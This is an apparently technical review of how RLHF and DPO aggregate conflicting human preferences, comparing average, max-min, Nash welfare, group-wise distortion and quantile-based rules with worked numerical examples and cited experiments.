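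They found the same disagreement in survey data from the Pew Research Center. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With rewards estimated from the answers of three political groups, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, while the average ranked "not at all likely" first. Because the rewards were estimated using a model of choice, the example shows that the two rules can disagree on realistic numbers, but it doesn't show which answer would satisfy people more.

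### What information about raters adds

The impossibility applies to anonymous labels, and even a little information about who gave them helps. Shirali and colleagues begin with data in which each person labels two comparisons. People who disagree with the majority on a comparison probably have different preferences if they would do so again, but the disagreement is mostly noise if they would often switch sides. Researchers can therefore use the paired labels to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, which they can't do with anonymous data.

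The method then corrects DPO's formula for the share of people who prefer a to b. Standard DPO treats this share as σ(d), where d is the mean reward gap. The corrected version is

share ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V,

where V is the variance of the gap across people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which measures the bend in the curve. In a small simulated test with three types of user, DPO favored a compromise with a low average reward. The corrected method favored the responses with the highest averages.

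However, the formula is accurate only when people's gaps are fairly close together. In the example with 80% at +1 and 20% at −10, the variance is 19.4, and the formula predicts that 116% of people favor the change.

If every type labels every pair, the average can be recovered exactly in the limit of unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues do this using only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a given type prefers a to b are exp(its reward gap). The odds of a unanimous vote for a over one for b are the product of the types' individual odds, which equals exp(the sum of the gaps). Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types gives the mean gap.

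This works even on the intensity example. If five types represent the population, four value the change at +1 and one at −10. The log-odds that a unanimous vote favors the change are −6, and dividing by five gives −1.2, the correct mean. However, the five types would vote unanimously only about once in 190 tries, so nearly all the comparisons would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

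They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on a dialogue dataset relabeled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The researchers asked the simulated users about each pair repeatedly until the users agreed, which would be expensive with people. A reward model trained on these unanimous labels matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

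A more practical option is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for ordinary DPO. This uses all the labels, but it requires training and storing several models and knowing which type each rater belongs to.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

If average satisfaction can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons, the next best goal is to limit how much of it a method can lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the best possible average.

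They assume that a person's satisfaction with a response, u, runs from 0 to 1, and that the person prefers a to b with probability σ(s × (u(a) − u(b))), where s is the same for everyone and measures how sharply choices respond to satisfaction. They also assume one prompt with a fixed list of responses and an unlimited number of comparisons. Unless stated otherwise, the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

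Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setting, with Nash learning, which trains a policy to do at least as well as any rival policy in head-to-head comparisons. The table gives approximate distortion for large s, both with no limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and with a fixed limit. When there is a limit, distortion compares the policy with the best policy within that limit.

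| Method | Policy free to move | Policy near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least s/2 | at least s/2 |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least s, at most of order s² | can grow exponentially in s |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)). If people choose their worst response over their best 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The upper limit for RLHF with a free policy is the square of the Nash learning bound, or about 5.5.

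The lower limit for all methods comes from a small group with strong preferences. Suppose s = 4.6 and 2.3% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from response a and 0 from everything else. The other 97.7% get 0 from a and 0.01 from every other response. Comparisons between any two responses then split evenly, so a method with one comparison per person can't tell a from the rest. But a's average satisfaction is 0.023, while the others average 0.0098. With a long list of responses, a method will probably miss a and lose a factor of about 2.3 in average satisfaction.

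RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Suppose almost everyone values response a at 1/s, b at 0 and c at 1, and a small minority values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Nearly all the comparisons include c, so the scores of a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. Both usually lose, but the minority's support can give b slightly more wins and therefore a higher score. At s = 4.6, a minority of 4% is enough for this to happen, and a's average satisfaction (0.21) is five times b's (0.04). At s = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and the ratio is 500.

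The problem would not arise if the policy could produce c, which has the highest score and the highest average. But in this example the reference model almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents the policy from moving there. That effectively leaves a and b, and the policy moves to b. Nash learning avoids the problem because its policy must be preferred at least half the time against every policy within the same limit, including one that mostly produces a.

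Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even at a fixed s, when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They point out that this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* with an analysis of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping among the existing defenses against policies that exploit a reward model's errors. Oko and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model produces. In a representative range of KL penalties, they find a distortion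 of about s × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. If some response is a thousand times more common in the comparisons than in the reference model's output, B is at least 6.9. When the two sources match, the distortion is of order s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The reply narrows the scope of the earlier bound. The exponential example still holds for RLHF without clipping when the mismatch is extreme. Gölz and colleagues had noted the mismatch and left open the matched case, which the new result resolves. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* also reports that some loss is unavoidable when the sources differ, but describes it as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

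A developer is probably close to the favorable case if its raters compare the reference model's own answers, but may not be if it trains on a public dataset of other models' answers. Both papers measure only the average across everyone, so a particular group can fare badly even when distortion is low.

### The sign estimator

Distortion bounds have to hold for every possible population, including very lopsided ones. Aouad and colleagues show that the ranking by average satisfaction can be recovered from anonymous labels if disagreement is symmetric. Their sign estimator keeps the usual data and reward model but changes the loss. In place of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), it minimizes the average of

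−sign(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The new loss counts how many labels the scores get right, and the size of the gap has no effect.

The symmetry condition is that, for any pair of responses, personal gaps above the population's mean gap by any given amount are as common as those below it by the same amount. Labels then split evenly when the mean gap is zero, and otherwise the majority prefers the response with higher average satisfaction. Scores that agree with as many labels as possible therefore rank responses by average satisfaction. The standard loss can still get the ranking wrong under the same condition.

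Symmetry has to hold for the gap between two responses, and symmetric opinions of each response separately aren't enough. The condition allows for large differences between people, and it holds in a common economic model where preferences are normally distributed. A small minority with strong feelings violates it. In the example with 80% at +1 and 20% at −10, most of the labels favor the change, so the sign estimator would approve it too. When its scores are unrestricted and raters compare all pairs equally often, the estimator picks the ranking that agrees with the most labels. Voting theorists call this the Kemeny rule, and it uses no information about intensity beyond what is in the pooled shares.

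The estimator recovers the order of the scores, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. Aouad and colleagues show that when scores are linear in the features, the fitted weights have the right direction and only their overall scale is unknown, so changing β can compensate for the unknown scale. This isn't true of scores in general. In the linear case, the error in the direction shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data.

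Minimizing the new loss exactly is computationally hard because small changes in the scores usually leave it unchanged, so they don't indicate how to adjust the scores. In practice, Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

Their experiments used 200 simulated people based on real survey participants who had each answered about 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear reward function to each person's estimates and treated the average of the 200 functions as the truth. The angle between the fitted weights and the true average was 63° with the standard loss and about 41° with the sign estimator. The fitted scores ordered 11.6% of pairs differently from the true average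 with the standard loss and 8.2% with the sign estimator. When the researchers increased the variance between people twelvefold, these shares rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

The simulated preferences were not designed to be symmetric, so the gains don't depend on the condition holding exactly. But the true rewards were linear by construction, and the method is weakest when minorities feel strongly, which a language model's guesses about 200 people may understate. The researchers also compared the sign estimator with a method that sorts raters into groups and fits a reward model to each. That method did better than the standard loss with two groups, and worse with three or five groups than with two. The sign estimator beat all of these, and it doesn't require data on which labels came from the same person.

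## Protecting the worst-off group

The max-min rule chooses the response whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. In the example with groups A, B and C, that is response z, which no group rates below 4. The average rule chooses x instead. Group C rates z three points higher than x, group B rates it two points higher, and group A rates it five points lower. Group sizes have no effect, so the max-min rule would still choose z if group C were 1% of the population.

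The best-known argument for the rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1971 he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi imagined a similar choice, but thought that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would maximize the average.

A developer can maximize the worst-off group's reward for each single response or for a policy's average over responses, and the results can differ. Suppose response A is worth 10 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, response B is worth 0 to group 1 and 10 to group 2, and response C is worth 4 to both. Of the three responses, C has the highest minimum. But a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time is worth 5 to each group on average, so it beats always giving C, even though half the answers each person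 gets are worthless to them.

### Between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a formula that has the average and the minimum as special cases. If N people's satisfaction with a response is r₁, …, r_N, its score is

(1/α) × log[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N],

or the plain average when α is zero. This is an exponential mean. As α falls below zero, the least satisfied people count for more, and in the limit the score is the minimum. Positive values of α favor the most satisfied people instead.

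| Rule | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.05 | 5.40 | 4.00 | x |
| Exponential mean, α = −0.5 | 3.33 | 4.66 | 4.00 | y |
| Exponential mean, α = −1 | 2.42 | 3.80 | 4.00 | z |
| Nash welfare | 4.44 | 5.09 | 4.00 | y |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | z |

In the example, y wins when α is between about −0.12 and −0.87, and z wins below that. These values depend on the satisfaction scale. If it ran from 0 to 20, α would have to be half as large to give the same results.

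Park and colleagues defend the formula with six axioms. One, the Pigou–Dalton principle, is that moving some satisfaction from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not make the outcome worse, provided the two don't change places. The formula meets this axiom only if α is zero or negative. Another is that adding the same amount to everyone's satisfaction should not change the ranking. The formula meets that too, but adding 10 to group C's scores alone changes the winner at α = −1 from z to y.

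Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash for his work on bargaining, multiplies people's satisfaction instead of adding it. When groups differ in size, we raise each group's satisfaction to the power of its population share, so the score of x is 9^0.6 × 2^0.25 × 1^0.15, or 4.44. Doubling one person's satisfaction from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling another's from 4 to 8.

Nash welfare also belongs to the family of power means, (Σ w(g) × u(a, g)^p)^(1/p). The power mean equals the average at p = 1, approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p becomes very negative. In the example, z overtakes y when p falls slightly below −2.

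Nash welfare partly avoids the problem of choosing units. Multiplying group C's scores by ten changed the winner under the average rule, but under Nash welfare it multiplies every response's score by the same factor, so y still wins. But the zero point matters, and adding 10 to group B's scores makes x win. Nash's own version of the rule subtracts a baseline from each person's satisfaction before multiplying. Park and colleagues report that Zhong and co-authors studied this version for reward models, with each person's lowest reward as the baseline. With that baseline, x and z score zero in the example, because each is some group's least favorite response, so y wins.

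### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with the max-min rule in *MaxMin-RLHF*, and much of the later research on protecting groups builds on their method. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model.

Suppose a group makes up a share η of the raters and prefers response a to b with probability p, while everyone else does so with probability q. The pooled share preferring a is ηp + (1 − η)q, which differs from p by (1 − η)|p − q|. A reward model fitted to the pooled data is therefore wrong about the group, and the error is larger when the group is smaller or its preferences differ more from everyone else's. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the distance between the fitted reward parameters and the group's own. They also bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for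 that group.

The proof assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in the features, and a Bradley–Terry model that reproduces the pooled shares exactly, which is usually impossible when people disagree. With more than two groups, it applies only to a group that differs from some other group more than the remaining groups do. "Impossibility" is a strong word for the result, because if two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can be ideal for both, including one trained with the max-min rule. The bounds help show who loses from pooling, but they don't show that max-min is the right remedy.

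The method first has to find the groups, because preference datasets rarely record them. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for data from a mixture of unknown sources. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure then assigns each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable. For example, if one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 (a product of 0.43) and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 (a product of 0.21), the rater joins the first model's group. The procedure then refits each model to its group's comparisons and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them.

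The algorithm trains the policy in short steps. At each step, it calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. In the running example, group C is never more satisfied with a response than the other groups are, so every update would use group C's reward model. With β = 1 and a reference model that produces the three responses equally often, the final policy produces z 84% of the time, y 11% and x 4%. Group C's average satisfaction is 3.65, compared with 1.55 under the policy that maximizes the population average.

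These averages cover all prompts, so a group could get poor answers on the subject it cares about most and still not count as the worst off. Finding the worst-off group also requires a common zero point. Shirali and colleagues showed that comparisons can't determine one, so the developer has to set it by some convention.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of the preferences were for positive reviews and 20% for short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' wishes were compatible.

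A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The procedure sorted all the raters into the correct groups after four rounds. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, the model's accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

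GPT-4 also compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Tulu model, for three pairs of groups. The max-min policies won 54.5% to 60% of comparisons for every group. The single-reward policies trained on data split ten to one won 54% to 56% for the majority and 45% to 46% for the minority. Switching to max-min lowered the majority's win rate by about one percentage point at most, even compared with the best single-reward policy. But the max-min policies were trained on groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with single-reward policies also trained on equal-sized groups. Those policies won 52% to 54% for the second group in each pair, compared with 56% to 60% for max-min. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences may be due to chance.

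In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues isolate the effect of giving each group its own reward model. They simulated 971 comparisons by 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, then sorted the raters into three clusters using the text and length of the answers each rater preferred. Fitting one reward model per cluster, instead of one for everybody, raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

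The study describes two of its groups as minorities, but all three had 20 raters, so the results show the effect of incompatible preferences but not of group size. About a quarter of the raters were held out for testing, or roughly 80 comparisons per group, so the change in the gap could easily be chance. The improvement in overall accuracy is much larger and less likely to be chance. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and nobody trained a policy on them, so the study doesn't test the max-min rule itself.

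### When the worst-off group is small

A rule designed to protect a small group can still serve it badly. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated a version of the film-review experiment with different proportions of minority data. MaxMin-RLHF treated the two groups similarly only once the minority's share reached about 20% of the data.

The cause is estimation error. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times larger than for a model trained on all the data. The max-min rule makes this worse because it trains the policy on the worst-off group's reward model, which is the least accurate one if that group is small.

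Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the error by sharing one layer across the groups' reward models. The layer learns a few traits, such as brevity or correctness, from everyone's comparisons, and each group has its own weights on those traits. If there are two traits and the weights sum to one, each group's part of the model is a single number, which a few comparisons can estimate fairly well. The researchers then train the policy with the max-min rule as before.

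They state that every group's error now shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. That seems too strong, because a group's weights can be learned only from its own comparisons. If a group supplied none, data from other people could not determine its weights. Park and colleagues' analysis of a similar design for individual raters is more plausible. Their bound has one term for the shared part, which shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and another for the rater's own weights, which shrinks only as that rater makes more comparisons.

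In the tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, the majority wanted short film reviews, and the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment but also somewhat about length. In a second task, which used school mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones, while both gave some weight to a correct answer. The table shows the minority's average score, with the last row giving the score of a max-min policy trained on the true rewards.

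| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helped at every proportion on the reviews. On the mathematics problems, it helped only up to 10%, and separate models did better at 15% and 20%. A likely reason is that the shared traits don't describe any group perfectly, so a group with enough data of its own does better without them. The separate models also did worse on mathematics at 5% than at 1%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. All these tests assumed that the developer knew which group each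 rater belonged to.

Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much extra data the max-min rule needs to identify the worst-off group. The amount grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as much data. However, the proof treats the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy is most spread out across responses, which can't be true for every choice of zero point. In the running example, if we add 10 to group C's scores, it is no longer the worst off, but its ideal policy doesn't change.

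### Extreme demands

The max-min rule ignores group size, so a tiny group can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose we add a group D that makes up 0.1% of the population and rates x, y and z at 0, and a fourth response, w, that everyone rates at 1. The rule now chooses w, which raises group D from 0 to 1 but gives everyone else 1 instead of the 4 they would get from z. Nash welfare also chooses w, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The exponential mean at α = −1 takes group size into account and still chooses z, which scores 3.95 compared with 1 for w.

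People who favor the max-min rule can argue that satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure. Rawls measured how well off people were by goods such as rights, opportunities and income, so having expensive tastes didn't give anyone a stronger claim. A developer could similarly measure whether an answer gives each group accurate, usable information, rather than how much the group likes it. But preference comparisons don't measure that, and someone would have to decide what counts as a useful answer.

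Raters can also exaggerate. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters score two answers in percentages. All but one give the first answer 20% and the second 80%, and the remaining rater gives them 60% and 40%. A minimum rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to 33% and 67%. If the lone rater claims to favor the first answer by 87% to 13%, the result becomes 60% to 40%, which is that rater's real opinion, no matter how many others disagree.

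A group that no response can please causes a similar problem even if it reports its ratings honestly. Suppose group C rates x and y at 1 and z at 1.1. The rule still chooses z, which group C rates 0.1 higher than y and everyone else rates two points lower. If group C rated all three responses at 1, the minimums would be tied, and a refinement called leximin would choose y by comparing the next worst-off group. But leximin has no effect when the minimums differ even slightly.

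A better reply is to compare each group's satisfaction with the best it could have had, and to choose the response that minimizes the largest loss. In the original example, the largest loss is 4 points with x (group B), 3 with y (group A) and 5 with z (group A), so this rule selects y. A group that dislikes every response equally loses nothing whichever one wins, so it no longer controls the result. Adding a constant to one group's scores also has no effect, which removes the problem of the zero point. However, the units still matter, and adding a new response can change how the existing ones compare, because it may raise the best that some group could have had.

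Developers can also settle for a minimum standard, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do by limiting the harm to any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a similar method by Latham and Moharrami, which sets a fixed floor for each protected group. With group D included, no response meets a floor of 2, so the developer has to lower the floor or exclude the group. Another option is to maximize the average satisfaction of, say, the worst-off tenth of people, which limits the influence of any group much smaller than that.

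### Choosing the groups

A group's average can hide low scores from a minority within it. Suppose group A's score of 4 for response z is the average of two subgroups. Five-sixths of its members rate z at 4.8, and the rest, who are a tenth of the whole population, rate it at 0. All of group A's members rate x at 9 and y at 6, as before. With three groups, the max-min rule chooses z. If we count the two subgroups separately, the lowest scores are 1 for x, 2 for y and 0 for z, so the rule chooses y.

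Merging groups can also change the result. If we treat B and C as one group, its average satisfaction is 1.63 with x, 4.50 with y and 4.00 with z. The lowest group average for y is now 4.50, so y wins. Expectation-maximization requires the developer to choose the number of groups, so choosing two instead of three could change the outcome from z to y even though nobody's preferences have changed.

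If the whole population is treated as a single group, max-min becomes the average rule. If every person is a separate group, no minority's preferences can be averaged away, but each person supplies very little data. The person with the lowest estimated satisfaction is then likely to be someone whose satisfaction the model has badly underestimated. The choice of groups is therefore partly a decision about how much inequality to allow and partly a compromise to keep the estimates reliable.

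Groups inferred from the data may also fail to match any real division between people. In the experiment by Gopinadh and colleagues, the clusters' agreement with the true groups scored 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers had built three distinct groups into the data. Demographic categories are easier to explain and check, but they may not follow the disagreements that matter. Brodkey and colleagues cite earlier warnings from research on subgroup fairness that guarantees for broad demographic groups can hide large errors in narrower ones.

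People also belong to several groups at once. A parent who works from home may want something that neither parents nor home workers want on average. Treating every combination as a separate group would reveal this, but 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations, most with few or no raters.

### Separate guarantees for overlapping groups

If the system knows something about each user, it can give different people different answers. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, tells the policy which group each user belongs to and minimizes the largest DPO loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group can be far from the best result it could have had even when its loss isn't the largest. The method may also focus on the wrong group, because if one group's members choose almost at random, its loss stays high whatever the policy does.

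Brodkey and colleagues instead compare every group with its own best outcome. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. For each group, the algorithm keeps a list of probabilities for the possible responses. It answers a user from a weighted mixture of the lists for all the user's groups. The algorithm needs only one comparison from each rater, which it uses to update the lists and weights of all that rater's groups. The final policy averages the policies from every round of training.

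The guarantee uses Gölz and colleagues' measure of distortion, but applies it to each group separately. The measure compares a group's average satisfaction with the average it would get from the best single policy for its members under the same KL limit. As the data grow, the bound for every group approaches the one for Nash learning across the whole population. If a group's members share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the bound approaches 1, meaning no loss.

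In the running example, with no KL limit, this method would learn to give x to group A, y to group B and z to group C. The average satisfaction would be 7.50, higher than any single response can achieve. Group C's satisfaction would still be 4, the highest that any available response can give it.

The amount of data the algorithm needs depends little on the number of groups but heavily on the size of the smallest one. The guarantee for a group depends on how many raters belong to it, so giving a group that is 1% of the population the same guarantee as the whole population takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total, unless the developer collects extra labels from the group's members.

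Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. One of the six overlapping groups was everyone, and the others were defined by age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mixture, and 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. Training on pooled preferences raised average satisfaction but left the worst-off group less satisfied than no training would have.

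In a second test, an AI model played different kinds of reader and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the new algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning.

In these main tests, people always chose the option they had rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite in that case, so it provides no guarantee. The advantage remained when the researchers added realistic noise to the choices (1.09 against 1.27 for the coffees). However, they chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. A list of four or six options is also much simpler than everything a language model could write.

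The method also depends on knowing which groups a user belongs to when the answer is given, which may require personal information that people don't want to share. It works only when people can receive different answers. If a whole committee will read the same summary, the developer still has to decide whose preferences the summary should follow.

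## Satisfying a chosen share of the population

When everyone will read the same answer, a developer can promise a certain level of satisfaction to a chosen share of people, say 80%, and accept that the rest may fall below it. Under the max-min rule, the 0.1% of people in group D could force everyone else to accept a response they rate 1. Group D is too small to do this when the promise covers only 80% of people, but that promise sets no limit on how dissatisfied the remaining 20% can be.

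### Two ways to state the requirement

The satisfied share S(a, t) is the fraction of people whose satisfaction with response a is at least t. The satisfaction quantile Q(a, q) is the highest level that all but a share q of people reach:

Q(a, q) = the largest t for which S(a, t) ≥ 1 − q.

Requiring the 20% quantile to be at least 5 is therefore the same as requiring at least 80% of people to reach 5. If 80% reach 5, the highest level that 80% reach, which is the 20% quantile, is at least 5. Conversely, if 80% reach some level above 5, they also reach 5.

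The definition above and one from finance give different quantiles only when the size of some group exactly equals the cut-off. For example, response y gives 85% of people a 6 and the other 15% a 2. Under the definition above, y's 15% quantile is 6, because exactly 85% of people reach 6. Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, treat such cases the same way. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the finance definition, the smallest level such that at least a share q of outcomes are at or below it, which makes y's 15% quantile 2. Under their definition, "the 15% quantile is at least t" means that fewer than 15% of people fall below t, instead of at most 15%.

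The table applies both measures to the example with groups A, B and C.

| Measure | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (50% quantile) | 9 | 6 | 4 | x |
| 20% quantile | 2 | 6 | 4 | y |
| 10% quantile | 1 | 2 | 4 | z |
| Share of people at 5 or above | 60% | 85% | 0% | y |

Response z wins at any quantile below 15%, y wins from 15% up to 40%, and x wins at 40% and above. The winner changes at 15% because the developer can then leave out group C, and at 40% because the developer can then leave out both B and C.

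Although the two measures state the same requirement, maximizing one can lead a developer to a different choice than maximizing the other. Everyone rates z at 4, just below the threshold of 5, so its satisfied share is zero. If we lower the threshold to 4, z's share rises to 100% and it wins. If we raise the threshold to 7, x wins because it is the only response that anyone rates that high.

A developer who cares about the average as well can use the satisfied share as a constraint:

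maximize ū(a), subject to S(a, t) ≥ 1 − q.

With a threshold of 5 and a required share of 80%, only y qualifies, so it wins despite x's higher average. With a threshold of 2 and a required share of 85%, x also qualifies and wins because its average is higher. A policy that varies its answers can do slightly better than a single response if we judge each person's satisfaction by their average over those answers. For example, giving x 25% of the time and y 75% of the time leaves group A with 6.75 and group B with exactly 5. This still satisfies 85% of people at the threshold of 5, and it raises the population average from 5.40 with y alone to 5.56.

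No policy can meet a 90% requirement at a threshold of 5, because group C makes up 15% of the population and no response gives it more than 4. The developer has to lower the threshold to 4, in which case z qualifies, or lower the share to 85%, in which case y does.

### The same idea under other names

"Satisfaction quantile" is not an established term, but economists have studied the idea since at least the 1980s, mostly for one person choosing between uncertain outcomes. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986), Charles Manski analyzes two models of such a choice. In the first, the person maximizes a fixed quantile of the utilities that might result. In the second, as defined in the version published in 1988, the person maximizes the probability that utility exceeds a fixed critical value. If we replace possible outcomes with people, the quantile becomes the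 satisfaction quantile, and the probability becomes the satisfied share, except for how exact ties are treated.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that maximizing the lowest quantile gives the max-min rule, while maximizing the highest gives the opposite rule, which depends only on the best outcome. Choosing a lower quantile therefore makes the decision more cautious. When the quantile is taken over a population, it determines whose satisfaction the developer maximizes, counting up from the worst-off person.

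Chambers (2007), in *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, applies the idea to a population. He assumes that utilities are comparable between people, and requires that transforming everyone's utility by the same increasing function transforms society's utility by that function too. Together with a mild Pareto condition, this implies that society's utility is a quantile of individual utilities.

To see why, suppose three people have utilities of 2, 4 and 9, and society's utility is their average, 5. Some increasing function leaves 2, 4 and 9 unchanged but moves 5 to 6. Nobody's utility has changed, so society's should still be 5, but under the requirement it becomes 6. To avoid this contradiction, society's utility must always equal some person's utility, as a quantile does.

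*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a satisfaction quantile to generate statements that represent people's opinions. A language model is asked for the statement that maximizes the r-th highest utility in a group. For 100 people, r = 100 maximizes the lowest utility, r = 1 maximizes the highest, and r = 80 maximizes the 20% quantile. The language model works from people's descriptions of their views, so the method doesn't involve training a reward model.

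Engineers call a requirement that a certain share be satisfied a chance constraint. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes one for language models and rewrites it as an average in which a response counts as 1 if its reward reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Similarly, the satisfied share of a population is the average rule applied to scores of 1 for satisfied people and 0 for everyone else. In practice, a smooth curve would have to replace the jump from 0 to 1, as with the sign estimator. Dhillon and colleagues train with constraints on average rewards instead, and the probabilities in their chance constraints are over prompts and responses, not people.

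None of these works trains a reward model or policy to raise a satisfaction quantile across people with conflicting preferences. The criterion is almost untested for that purpose, and the case for it rests mainly on its mathematical properties.

### Extreme reports

One of those properties is resistance to exaggeration. If the scale allowed group C to rate y at −100 instead of 2, y's average would fall from 5.40 to −9.90, but its 20% quantile would still be 6. In general, if a share e of people misreport their satisfaction in any way, the reported quantile at q lies between the true quantiles at q − e and q + e. In the example, y wins at the 20% quantile no matter how 5% of the population misreport.

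The protection ends abruptly. If 6% of the population, all from groups A and B, rated y at 0, then 21% of people would rate it below 6. The 20% quantile of y would drop to 2, and z would win.

Low quantiles also offer much less protection against manipulation than high ones. At the 5% quantile, slightly more than 5% of people can pull any response's score down as far as they like. Lowering the quantile to protect smaller groups therefore also reduces the number of people needed to manipulate the result. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a rule that accepts every option approved by at least a share α of people, and proves that a group can't veto options on its own if its share is 1 − α or less. When the rule requires 80% approval, a group of 20% can't block anything that everyone else approves, while any larger group can block everything.

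### Comparing levels of satisfaction

A quantile depends only on the order of people's satisfaction levels, not on the distances between them. If we replace everyone's scores with their logarithms, the average rule becomes Nash welfare and selects y instead of x. Every quantile still selects the same option as before, because the logarithm keeps the scores in the same order.

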